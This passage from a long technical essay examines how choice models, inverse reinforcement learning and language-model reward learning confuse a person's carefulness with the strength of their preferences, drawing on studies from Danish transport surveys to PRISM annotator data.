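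Hess and Rose then let tastes vary too, first with normal and then with lognormal distributions. The table shows the log-likelihoods (less negative numbers mean a better fit).

| How the time and cost weights vary | Normal tastes | Lognormal tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | −9,664 | −9,463 |
| Independently, with random scale | −9,367 | −9,326 |
| With correlation | −9,654 | −9,327 |
| With correlation and random scale | −9,347 | −9,324 |

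With normal tastes, adding random scale improves the log-likelihood by about 300 nats, whether or not the weights are correlated. But adding scale also changes the shape of the distribution, because the product of a normal and a lognormal variable is skewed and has fat tails. Changing from independent normal to independent lognormal tastes gains 201 nats with no random scale and no extra parameters. The normal distribution was a bad choice here anyway, since the estimates in the first row imply that about 35% of people prefer longer journeys and 9% prefer to pay more.

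With lognormal tastes, adding random scale does not change the shape of their distribution, because the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal. Adding random scale to a model with independent tastes improves the log-likelihood by 136 nats, and so does allowing the tastes to be correlated. The two resulting models are the same model written in two ways, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error.

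The two versions nevertheless suggest different conclusions about people. In the version with random scale, scale accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the time weight and 61% for the cost weight. The version with correlation has no scale term. The model in the last row includes both random scale and correlation, and has one more parameter than the data can determine. Its estimate of the scale variation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

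### Correlated tastes look like scale

Random scale could look like correlated tastes in the Danish survey because the correlation was positive. When scale varies, people with a large weight on time also have a large weight on cost. But tastes can be correlated for other reasons. In Hess and Train's example of households buying efficient appliances, those that respond strongly to rebates also respond strongly to cheap financing. Some households dislike borrowing and want rebates instead, which lowers the correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine both effects with any variation in scale, and the data do not show how much each contributes.

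Most researchers who use G-MNL assume that δ_i is uncorrelated across attributes, so scale is the only possible source of correlation between the weights. With ten attributes, a single parameter must then account for 45 correlations. Hess and Train conclude that this parameter captures correlation from any source, to the extent that one parameter can. Allowing correlation in δ_i does not solve the problem, because if the model uses lognormal scale and normal tastes, the estimated scale variation will be whatever part of the variation is closer to lognormal than normal.

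Analysts can at least test the restriction by fitting a mixed logit with all the correlations free and checking whether replacing them with a single scale parameter significantly worsens the fit. Both models need the same distribution for each weight taken separately, or the test will also pick up differences in shape. If the fit is not significantly worse, the correlations are consistent with scale variation alone, but the data set may also be too small to reveal other sources of correlation.

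In 2013, Keane and Wasi compared models in this way on ten data sets. As Hess and Train report, models simpler than the one with free correlations were often acceptable. But the best model had free correlations on some data sets, scale as the only source of correlation on others, and no correlation on still others. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a restriction that worked on one data set will work on another.

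The G-MNL results have a further problem. Choice models often include a constant for each option, which represents, for example, how much people like the bus apart from its speed and price. When Fiebig and colleagues multiplied these constants by the random scale in S-MNL, the estimates often became extremely large, apparently because some people choose the same option whatever its attributes. They therefore left the constants unscaled in both S-MNL and G-MNL. Hess and Train object that noise would shrink the constants along with every other weight, so a model that scales only the other weights does not represent variation in scale.

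### Measuring tastes in money

Scale cancels when one weight is divided by another. Economists often divide by the weight on cost, which gives a person's willingness to pay (WTP) for an attribute. Models in "WTP space" estimate this ratio directly. For the driving commuters, the value of a route is

c_i × (tolls + v_i × minutes)

where c_i is the weight on tolls and v_i is the value of a minute, measured in tolls. The attentive commuter has effective weights of −2 on minutes and −6 on tolls, so c is −6 and v is 1/3. The distracted commuter's weights are −0.2 and −0.6, so c is −0.6 and v is again 1/3. The entire difference between them is in c.

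Many researchers therefore call c the scale parameter. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) explains that this is misleading because c measures how much a person minds paying, which can vary for reasons unrelated to noise. Suppose a commuter gets a pay rise and now minds tolls half as much, but minds lost minutes as much as before. Then c halves and v doubles. An analyst who treated income as a scale effect would let it change c but not v, and would miss the change in willingness to pay.

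With fixed weights, WTP space is the same model as "preference space", the usual form with one weight per attribute. The two are also equivalent in latent class models, the econometric name for mixtures with a finite number of types, unless a class ignores cost entirely or the analyst restricts weights across classes. Some researchers nonetheless treat the two forms as rivals, and Hess lists four studies in which preference space fitted better and four in which WTP space did.

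For continuous distributions, the two forms can differ because independence means different things in each. If c and v are independent, people who mind tolls more also mind minutes more, as they would if scale varied. If the weights on tolls and minutes are independent, people who mind tolls more will pay less to save a minute. If one form fits better, its independence assumption suits the data better. The two forms are equivalent when the weights are lognormal and all their correlations are free.

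### Scale-adjusted latent classes

Market researchers and health economists often want a few types that they can describe to a client or a minister. Ordinary latent class models tend to produce too many, and some of the types seem to differ mainly in noise. Magidson and Vermunt introduced the scale-adjusted latent class (SALC) model in 2007 to deal with this. Each person belongs to one preference class and one scale class, and their weight on item j is

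exp(λ_s) × w_jk

where k is the preference class, s is the scale class, and λ is set to zero for one scale class as a reference. This is the two-layer mixture with only a few levels of β.

In *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments*, Magidson (2018) applies it to a survey about healthcare reform in Australia. Respondents saw 15 lists, each with seven or eight principles such as equity or value for money, and picked the most and least important in each. Flynn had earlier suggested that people in such surveys usually fall into three groups: one that values equity, one that values efficiency, and one that values investment in future health.

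As Magidson added classes to the ordinary model, BIC (lower is better) kept falling past three classes, going from 22,566 with one class to 20,716 with six. In the four-class model, the largest class contained 39% of respondents, and its weights were only about a third as spread out as those of the other classes. Setting all of that class's weights to zero slightly improved BIC. Its members may have had no strong views on the principles, or they may have had the same views as everyone else and answered carelessly.

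With three preference classes and three scale classes, the SALC model had a BIC of 20,974, compared with 21,405 for three ordinary classes. The preference classes broadly matched Flynn's groups. In the noisiest scale class, which held 31% of respondents, the weights were about a seventh of those in the least noisy class. Magidson, whose company makes the software, considers it an advantage that the model also assigns these respondents to preference classes. However, their answers are so noisy that many of these assignments must be uncertain.

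Adjusting for scale did not settle the number of preference classes either. BIC kept falling as Magidson added classes, reaching 20,485 with six. Magidson chose three because BIC improved much less after that and the fourth class seemed redundant. This is a reasonable way to choose a readable summary, but it requires judging which differences matter.

Hess and Train's objection also applies here, since an ordinary mixture with one class per combination is more general. In the healthcare example, that mixture would have nine classes and 134 parameters, compared with 48 for the SALC model. An ordinary mixture with only six classes already has a better BIC than the SALC model with three preference classes. So when a SALC model fits better than an ordinary one with the same number of preference classes, the reason could be that it has more combinations. Its scale parameters also absorb any other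 correlation between weights within a class. Still, three preference classes are far easier to use than nine unrelated ones.

### Tying scale to something observed

Hess and Rose exempt models from their criticism if scale depends on something measured, such as a respondent's age or the number of options in a question, instead of being drawn at random. For instance, β could equal exp(a z), where z is the number of options and a is a parameter to estimate.

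This helps only if tastes do not vary with z in the same way. A model in which older people are noisier predicts the same choices as one in which older people care less about every attribute. The assumption is easier to defend for features of the question than for features of the person. Someone's dislike of walking is unlikely to change much between the third question and the thirtieth, but their attention may well fade. Hess and Rose warn that even these models can mistake unmodelled differences in taste for differences in scale. Hess and Train add that if scale also has a random part, the estimated effect of age will include any other age-related variation in the weights.

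Richer travellers, for example, may be willing to pay more to save time because they mind costs less, or because they mind delays and changes of train more. Hess shows that both explanations can give the same willingness to pay for every attribute. The explanations differ in the overall size of the weights, so choices can distinguish them only if the analyst assumes that richer and poorer travellers have the same error variance.

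The approach may also yield nothing. Fiebig and colleagues tried to explain scale with their subjects' characteristics and several measures of task complexity, including the numbers of options and attributes. They had so little success that they did not report the results.

Hess and Rose mention two other ways to distinguish scale from taste, which are to collect separate evidence about each person's scale or to use a model in which value is not linear in the taste parameters. They say choice modellers very rarely use such nonlinear models. Economists who study attitudes to risk, however, use them routinely.

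### Risk aversion and cognitive ability

Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The riskier lottery improves from one row to the next, so a person who makes no mistakes starts with the safer lottery and switches once. The more often someone picks the safer lottery, the more risk-averse they appear.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, explain how mistakes distort this measure by imagining two people, Ann and Beth, with identical attitudes to risk. Ann never errs, but Beth has a 20% chance of picking the wrong lottery in each row. On a ten-row list where Ann chooses the safer lottery three times, Beth makes 3.8 safe choices on average, because she has seven chances to err towards safety and only three to err towards risk. On another ten-row list, where Ann makes seven safe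 choices, Beth averages 6.2. Beth therefore looks more risk-averse than Ann on the first list and less risk-averse on the second.

If people with lower cognitive ability make more mistakes, the choice of list can create a positive or negative correlation between ability and risk aversion. Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds of list to the same large sample of Danes and found a negative correlation with one and a positive correlation with the other.

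They then fitted a model with one parameter for risk aversion and another for noise. People with lower cognitive ability appeared more risk-averse when the model did not let noise depend on ability. Once it did, ability was related to noise and had no significant relation to risk aversion. The result held for other utility functions and error models.

This is consistent with Hess and Rose. Risk aversion determines how someone trades safety against a larger prize, so it is part of the reward direction, and choices can reveal it if the questions are varied enough. Andersson and colleagues could not have learned from these choices whether the noisier people made more mistakes or cared less about the prizes. The false correlation arose because the analysis assumed equal noise for everyone. A mixture with one temperature makes the same assumption and can distort the trade-offs of its types in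 the same way.

Several earlier studies may have made this mistake. Experiments with a representative German sample, Chilean high school graduates and trainee truck drivers all found more risk aversion among people with lower cognitive ability. According to Andersson and colleagues, these experiments used lists on which mistakes make people look more risk-averse than they are. The study of truck drivers also included a list with the opposite bias, on which people with lower cognitive ability appeared less risk-averse, but that list involved losses, which people may treat differently. Another study used six lists, three with each bias, and found no relation between cognitive ability and risk aversion.

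People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own stocks, and the reason matters for policy. If they dislike risk, their choice may suit them and there is little reason to change it. If they avoid stocks by mistake, financial education or simpler products could make them better off.

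## Estimating a temperature for each person under one shared reward

In the Danish lottery data, assuming equal noise for everyone made people who err more often appear to have different attitudes to risk. The opposite assumption is that everyone has the same reward weights w and only β differs, so person i has effective weights β_i w. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues described a version of this assumption as common in earlier work on learning from several experts, and recent work on robots and language models uses it again.

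A model with one shared reward and a temperature for each person is a two-layer mixture with only one type. As within any type, the size of w cancels from the ratio between two people's β, so choices identify these ratios for the whole population. Fixing one scale, such as the length of w or one person's β, then determines everyone's β. With w at length 1, the careful commuters again have a β of 2.68 and the noisy ones 0.67. Interpreting these values as carefulness still requires the untestable assumption that everyone cares equally strongly.

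The assumption of a shared reward direction, by contrast, can be tested. With N people and k features, choices determine Nk effective weights, but the model has only k + N − 1 free parameters once one scale is fixed. The model therefore imposes (N − 1)(k − 1) constraints that the data could violate. For the twenty commuters and two features, there are 40 effective weights and 21 free parameters, which leaves 19 constraints, each requiring one of the other commuters to have the same trade-off as the first. With a single feature there are no constraints, and a shared reward fits any set of positive weights perfectly.

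### A dissenter who looks careless

Suppose a twenty-first commuter reads on the bus and enjoys longer rides. Like the others, this person dislikes walking, and has effective weights of (1.2, −0.6) for savings in walking and riding. This weight vector has length 1.34, twice the length of a noisy commuter's vector, and points 53 degrees away from the shared direction.

A shared-reward model can only give this person weights of the form (2t, t). If the commuter answers 30 walking questions and 30 riding questions in the expected proportions, the best t solves

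2/(1 + exp(−2t)) + 1/(1 + exp(−t)) = 2 × 0.769 + 0.354

where 0.769 and 0.354 are the commuter's true probabilities of saying yes to less walking and less riding. The solution is t = 0.32, so the fitted weights are about (0.64, 0.32). The noisy commuters' weights are (0.6, 0.3). On the length-1 convention, the dissenter's fitted β is 0.72 and theirs is 0.67, so the model reports two people of nearly equal carelessness who want the same thing.

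The percentage of yes answers to each kind of question shows where the fit fails. The last column is for a new question, which offers ten minutes less walking in exchange for twenty minutes more riding.

| | Less walking | Less riding | Less walking, more riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter's true choices | 77% | 35% | 92% |
| Shared-reward fit to the dissenter | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Noisy commuter | 65% | 57% | 50% |

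Detecting the problem requires separating the residuals by kind of question. The dissenter gives 3.4 more yeses than predicted on walking and 6.8 fewer on riding. Noise around the shared reward also produces residuals, but they do not tend to be positive on one kind of question and negative on the other. Overall agreement with the majority does not reveal the problem, because the dissenter says yes to 56% of the original 60 questions and a noisy commuter to 61%, a difference of about three answers.

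With 60 answers, freeing the ratio of this person's weights improves the log-likelihood by about 4 nats, so a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would detect the dissenter about 80% of the time. With 20 answers, it would do so only about 37% of the time. The test would also flag one in twenty people who share the reward, so in a large data set an analyst would need a stricter threshold or a search for groups of people with similar residuals. A two-layer mixture, which lets people differ in both temperature and reward, finds such a group when it gives dissenters a type of their own.

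The question in the last column is a sharper test. Someone with the shared reward is indifferent between its two options, so every β predicts 50%, but the dissenter says yes 92% of the time. Questions on which the shared reward predicts indifference are therefore useful, though an analyst who only wanted to measure β would leave them out because they contain no information about it.

A dissenter whose preferences are further from the majority's looks even noisier. Someone with weights of (−2.4, −1.2) is as careful as the careful commuters but wants the opposite. If β cannot be negative, the best fit for this person is β = 0, which describes random choice.

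### Precision and bias for each demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let demonstrators depart from the shared reward in two ways. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a precision β_i and a bias b_i, so that the effective weights are

β_i (w + b_i)

The bias b_i is an error in how demonstrator i perceives the true reward w. IRLEED estimates w, the biases and the precisions β_i together by following the gradient of the likelihood. For each demonstrator, it computes the discrepancy between the observed total of each feature and the total the current model predicts. The update to b_i reduces that demonstrator's discrepancy, while the update to w uses the sum of all demonstrators' discrepancies, each multiplied by β_i. The update to β_i raises it if the demonstrator earned more perceived reward than the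 model predicted and lowers it if they earned less. The method reduces to ordinary maximum entropy IRL when every β_i is 1 and every b_i is zero.

The likelihood cannot separate the three parts. For any w, setting b_i to the difference between w and demonstrator i's own reward fits the data equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but they note that it isn't the only maximiser and that they cannot guarantee its recovery. In fact, every w is a maximiser, including zero, which gives each demonstrator a separate reward.

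They address this by penalising the size of the biases, on the assumption that demonstrators' rewards differ only slightly from the common one. The penalty alone is not enough, because halving w and every b_i while doubling every β_i leaves the likelihood unchanged and cuts a squared penalty to a quarter. The penalised fit therefore keeps improving as all the rewards shrink towards zero. Presumably the starting values and the limited number of small training steps stop the algorithm from shrinking them far. In their gridworld experiment, for example, they first fitted w with everyone treated alike, then updated the biases and precisions, and repeated the cycle only twice.

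The β estimated for the bus-reading commuter depends on the weight on the penalty. Suppose w is fixed at its majority value, scaled to length 1, which is (0.89, 0.45). With a very heavy penalty, the bias is zero and the commuter's β is 0.72, as before. With a very light one, the model uses the smallest bias that fits the answers exactly, (−0.36, −0.72), and β rises to 2.24, close to that of the careful commuters. The same answers can thus place this person among the least precise commuters or the most precise. In both cases the model treats a liking for the bus as a defect, either in how the commuter chooses or in how the commuter perceives the true reward.

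A low β also reduces a person's influence on w. When the dissenter's β is 0.72 and a careful commuter's is 2.68, the dissenter's discrepancies count about a quarter as much in the update to the shared reward. This weighting is sensible for careless people, but it also entrenches the majority's reward against people who disagree with it.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested the method mainly by how well its policies performed. In the gridworld, they simulated five demonstrators with random precisions and biases, collected 40 trajectories from each, and repeated this 100 times for each of 121 combinations of precision and bias levels. On average, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward than those of ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased, which is evidence that a β for each person alone would not have been enough.

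In a simulated moon-landing task with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator. The same learning algorithm achieved only 0.68 times that return when it did not estimate a separate precision and bias for each demonstrator. In an offline version of the test with clean demonstrations, the two methods performed about equally.

These simulations drew each demonstrator's bias independently at random. Independent errors tend to cancel across demonstrators, so the common part of their rewards is a good estimate of the true reward. A bias that many people share does not cancel. If half the commuters enjoyed the bus, the fitted w would move towards their taste, and the likelihood would not identify either half as mistaken.

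A source of data can look poor for reasons unrelated to the people in it, as Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiment with two Atari games shows. They combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. In *Space Invaders*, the humans averaged 1,801 and the program 1,285. But the human recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing from the training environment. Every method learned badly from them alone. Combining the sources helped IRLEED, which scored 910, compared with 755 for the version without individual parameters. A low precision estimate for the human source in such data would be due to how the games were recorded, not how well the humans played.

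### Predicting rationality from annotator characteristics

People who rate language model outputs often give too few answers for a reliable individual β. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from what they know about each annotator. Their model of a comparison between outputs A and B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x) (r(A) − r(B))))

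where x lists the annotator's characteristics and β(x) is a weighted sum of them. Everyone shares the reward r, and two annotators with the same characteristics have the same β.

A weighted sum multiplied by a reward has the usual ambiguity, so Liu and colleagues fix the coefficient on the first characteristic at 1, which sets both the sign and the scale. If that characteristic really made annotators less reliable, this convention would reverse the signs of the fitted reward and all the other coefficients. The other coefficients are also measured relative to the first, so a coefficient of 0.2 does not mean that β is 20% higher.

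Finding the best coefficients for β with the reward held fixed is an easy problem with no false optima, as is finding the best reward with β held fixed, but finding both at once is not. The algorithm therefore alternates between small steps on each, and the proof that it converges to the true values requires a starting point close to them.

They applied the model to PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from several language models. They used the first turn of each conversation and turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. The reward is linear in 2,048 features that an existing language model computes from the text. The annotator characteristics include age, gender, education, religion, location and familiarity with language models. Some of the fitted coefficients, each relative to a baseline group, are:

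| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 |
| Located in the United States | 0.158 |
| Male | 0.053 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 |

A coefficient measures only how strongly a group's choices follow the shared reward, but Liu and colleagues interpret higher coefficients as higher rationality, and a β(x) of zero or less as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. Suppose all annotators are equally careful, and the effective reward gap between a long answer and a short one is 2 for those who like long answers and −2 for those who dislike them. If 90% of older annotators and 70% of younger annotators like long answers, the older group chooses the long answer 80% of the time and the younger group 65% of the time. The shared-reward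 model then gives the younger group a β only 44% as large as the older group's, even though both groups are equally careful.

The PRISM coefficients fit this explanation at least as well as one based on reliability. Fluency in English should directly help people judge English text, but its coefficient is far smaller than those for age and location, which plausibly affect what people want from a chatbot.

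The 95% confidence intervals are also too narrow for claims about people. The interval for ages 55–64 runs from 0.277 to 0.289. The theory behind it treats the comparisons as independent, but each person supplied about 28 of them. If people of the same age differ in carefulness or preferences, the number of people limits the precision of an age effect, and 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people contain much less information about age than the same number from 42,306 people. In simulations where the model was exactly right, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but those simulations did not include lasting differences between individuals.

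Liu and colleagues use the fitted uncertainty to choose among candidate answers, preferring one whose reward is high even at the bottom of its confidence interval. Another reward model usually scored these answers slightly higher than answers chosen by estimated reward alone. Both methods used the same estimated reward, so this comparison doesn't test whether annotators share a single reward.

### A separate β for each feature

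A person may also be more careful about some of the things they care about than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot cannot determine whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

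They give each feature j its own rationality level, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to

exp(Σ_j β_j w_j φ_j)

where φ_j is the trajectory's total for feature j. The effective weight on each feature is now β_j w_j. When β_j is near zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about w_j, and they look the same as those of an attentive person for whom w_j is zero. The model thus extends the scale ambiguity to the trade-offs. If each person could have a separate β for every feature, a shared reward would fit any effective weights with the right signs, and nearly all of the possible contradictions would disappear.

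The bus-reading commuter would then appear to attend to walking and ignore riding, with fitted effective weights of (1.2, 0). The large residuals on walking and riding no longer rule out a shared reward, because uneven attention explains most of them. The question that trades less walking for more riding is also weaker evidence, since someone who ignores riding accepts the trade-off 77% of the time. Inattention cannot explain a yes rate below one half for less riding. The dissenter's true rate is 35%, but with 30 riding questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would find it significantly below one half only about half the time.

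Merker and colleagues' method, ASQ, requests new demonstrations instead of trying to estimate the β_j and w_j separately from the original ones. It first looks for features whose values vary widely from one demonstration to the next, using simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore each feature to judge how much variation is normal. It then tells the person which feature is uncertain and asks for more demonstrations. In the final fit, the named feature has a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and the other features have the reverse. Both values were tuned on simulated people, so they do not measure anyone's attention.

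When a scene contains many objects, the method also uses a language model to first remove the features it predicts a typical person would consider unimportant. This avoids tiresome questions, but the robot will never ask about a removed feature, even if someone has an unusual concern about it.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm compared three ways of asking for more demonstrations: with no guidance, after showing the robot's attempt based on what it had learned, and with an explanation naming the neglected feature. The learned reward improved slightly, by 0.021, with the explanation, on a scale where the range of possible true rewards is 1. It worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt.

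Most of the improvement came from the assigned values of β. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, the reward in the explanation condition worsened by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions. When they applied the unequal weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. They had told participants to care about all four features, including the distance to the laptop. The assumption that wide variation came from inattention was therefore true by design, and the study could not show how often it would be wrong for people with their own preferences.

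### Bounds on suboptimality instead of a noise model

Another approach drops β. An analyst sets a bound on how far each demonstrator might be from optimal and keeps every reward consistent with those bounds. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start with one optimal expert and add others who are worse by at most a known amount. If the optimal driver takes one road, that road must be at least as good as the alternatives. If another driver, known to be at most 0.1 worse than optimal, takes a second road, that road can be at most 0.1 worse than the first. An imperfect driver's choices can therefore rule out rewards that the optimal driver's choices leave open, provided the two drivers choose differently.

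Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for an optimal expert. They describe demonstrator k by d_k, the share of discounted time spent on each combination of state and action. The demonstrator's suboptimality under reward r is

max over d of r · d − r · d_k

where d ranges over everything that some policy could achieve. The analyst declares an upper bound ε_k on this gap, and the feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set, never add them. It removes at least one if some reward in the current set would make the newcomer worse than the declared bound allows.

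They prove two results about recovering the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small average bound. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough that, for each badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound rules it out. The relevant bounds must also be nearly exact, because a bound that is too high satisfies the theory's basic assumption but rules out few rewards.

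Kim and colleagues contrast this with maximum entropy IRL when the analyst sets each β_k in advance from the declared bounds. They construct data on which this estimator keeps a constant error while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. Consider a version with two roads whose rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. One good driver takes the better road 99% of the time, and the analyst declares a bound of 0.01. Thirteen bad drivers always take the worse road, and the analyst declares a bound of 1, which allows any behavior. Suppose these bounds translate into β = 5 for the good driver and β = 1 for the others. The maximum entropy estimate then rates the worse road higher by at least 0.5, because the thirteen bad drivers together outweigh the good one despite their lower β. Rewards in the feasible set can rate the worse road higher by at most about 0.01.

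Giving the bad drivers a lower β would only increase how many of them it takes to make the estimate wrong, because Boltzmann noise cannot represent their systematic errors. With any positive β, the model assigns the better road a probability of at least one half, so when these drivers consistently choose the bad road, their choices count as evidence that it is good.

The result covers preset values of β, whereas IRLEED estimates them. Estimating them would not help here, because nothing in a shared-reward model indicates that the majority is wrong. With a free, non-negative β for each driver and no biases, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the worse road the higher reward and describes the thirteen bad drivers as perfectly careful and the good driver as choosing at random.

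The feasible-set method avoids the error because the analyst has given the good driver a tight bound and the bad drivers a loose one. If these were swapped, the method would favour the bad road. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be available, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data.

The bounds also require a fixed reward scale. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 multiplies every suboptimality gap by 0.1, so without one, shrinking any reward enough would make it satisfy any positive bound. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. Under any other scale, the bounds must change in proportion. Like β, a declared bound therefore describes how good someone's choices are only relative to an assumed reward scale.

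This approach treats any departure from optimal behaviour within ε_k as imperfection, whatever its cause. The feasible set is never empty, even when demonstrators disagree, because a constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies all the bounds. If one driver always takes the first road, another always takes the second, and both have a bound of 0.1, the feasible rewards for the two roads differ by at most 0.1. The two roads therefore have nearly equal shared rewards even if the drivers have strong, opposite preferences.

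The experiments tested differences in knowledge instead. In a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew about only one, and all had the same declared bound and the same preset β. When the feasible-set method selected the reward, the average suboptimality of the resulting optimal policy fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. In a similar language model experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred a fully correct response to a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, while maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%. Pooling partial knowledge this way makes sense when people share a goal, and neither experiment included demonstrators with different goals.

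### Whether carefulness belongs to the person

Using a single β for each person also assumes that the person is equally careful on every question. A model that predicts β from age and location makes this assumption even more strongly, because those characteristics don't change during a survey. Merker and colleagues list treating attention as fixed within a session as one of their method's limitations.

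In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt the assumption for people who rate language models. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Even well-informed people may lack a stable view on something they have not considered before. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and less stable when people judge political neutrality, harm or emotional support. The same annotator could then have a high β on factual questions and a low one on contested questions.

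Suppose a commuter answers half of the questions like the careful group (β = 2.68) and half like the noisy group (β = 0.67). On the shared direction, the best single β is about 1.47, which describes neither half. The careful answers look better than this β predicts, and the noisy answers look worse. If the careful half contains mostly walking questions, the fitted trade-off also shifts towards walking, and the person looks like a dissenter.

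A direct test of whether carefulness is a stable trait would estimate each annotator's β separately on two kinds of question and correlate the two estimates across annotators. If carefulness is stable, the correlation should be strong after correcting for estimation error. In short surveys, this error is large enough to weaken the uncorrected correlation even if carefulness is perfectly stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how inconsistent annotators affect results, using PRISM and a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Careless people who answer near the middle of the scale could explain the shift in averages, but the reversals are harder to explain by carelessness alone. Under a shared reward with non-negative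 β, everyone is at least as likely to choose the better option as the worse one, so careless people can weaken a majority but can reverse it only by chance in a small group. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistency as systematic and biased in one direction, which a β for each person does not capture.

Their diagnostics compare a person's answers with each other, whereas a shared-reward model compares them with everyone else's, so the two can give different results for the same person. If the bus-reading commuter is asked twice whether to trade less walking for more riding, and the answers are independent, they match about 85% of the time. For a commuter with the shared reward, they match 50% of the time at any β. Similarly, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent and still receive a low β because most others interpret the word differently.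 Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks cannot detect such differences in interpretation. But a low fitted β together with highly consistent answers is good evidence that the person is following a different standard rather than carelessly applying the shared one.

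## Which additional data can tell carefulness from strength of desire

More choices of the same kind cannot separate β from the size of the reward. Additional data can help if they add a factor to the likelihood that does not depend on βr alone:

P(choices, extra data | r, β) = P(choices | βr) × P(extra data | r, β)

If the second factor depends on β alone, or combines β and r in some way other than as a product, the two factors together can narrow down both β and r. Each kind of extra data also needs its own assumption, usually that some quantity is the same for everyone.

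### Questions with known answers

A survey could ask the twenty commuters which of two routes has the shorter walk. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so mistakes are evidence of inattention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend mixing such questions with ordinary ones to monitor annotators. The answers should be certain, because a question that careful people answer differently can't be used to identify careless people. The questions should also look like the rest of the task, so that annotators treat them the same way. A few tens to a hundred such questions are enough in practice.

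In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared golden questions that looked like ordinary ones with explicit instructions, such as to select the first option. They measured how much more accurate annotators who passed every check were on the rest of the task than those who failed at least one. This gap was larger for the golden questions.

One way to find golden questions at scale is to take the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets tested, the model matched the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. But this method finds questions on which most people agree, so a careful commuter who enjoys the bus could fail a golden question that assumes shorter rides are better. Factual questions are safer for separating carefulness from preference.

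Questions with known answers can distinguish choosing at random from being indifferent. A commuter who splits evenly on questions about riding but gets every factual question right is probably attentive and has no strong view on riding. This assumes that people pay equal attention to both kinds of question. It also misses some carelessness, since a person can read both routes correctly and still weigh them hastily.

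### Lapses put a ceiling on choice probabilities

Liu, Cai and colleagues model inattention either as a lower β or as occasional lapses. An annotator who lapses answers attentively with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a separate q in this way. If u is the effective reward gap when the person is attentive, then

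P(better option) = q / (1 + exp(−u)) + (1 − q) / 2

As u grows, this probability approaches q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2 and never exceeds it. Lowering β makes the Boltzmann curve rise more slowly, but it still approaches 100%.

The table compares two inattentive commuters with a careful one. The noisy commuter has effective weights of (0.6, 0.3), as before. The lapsing commuter has the same weights as the careful one, (2.4, 1.2), but attends to only 35% of the questions, so the probability of choosing the better option is at most 67.5%. Values are proportional to minutes saved.

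| Offer | Careful | Noisy | Lapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes less riding | 77% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 minutes less walking | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 20 minutes less walking | 99% | 77% | 67% |
| 40 minutes less walking | nearly 100% | 92% | 67% |

Questions with small stakes barely distinguish the noisy commuter from the lapsing one. If these were the only two candidates and the commuter was in fact lapsing, an analyst would need about 2,900 riding questions for the expected evidence to reach ten to one. The analyst would need only about 100 questions on 20 minutes of walking, or ten on 40 minutes.

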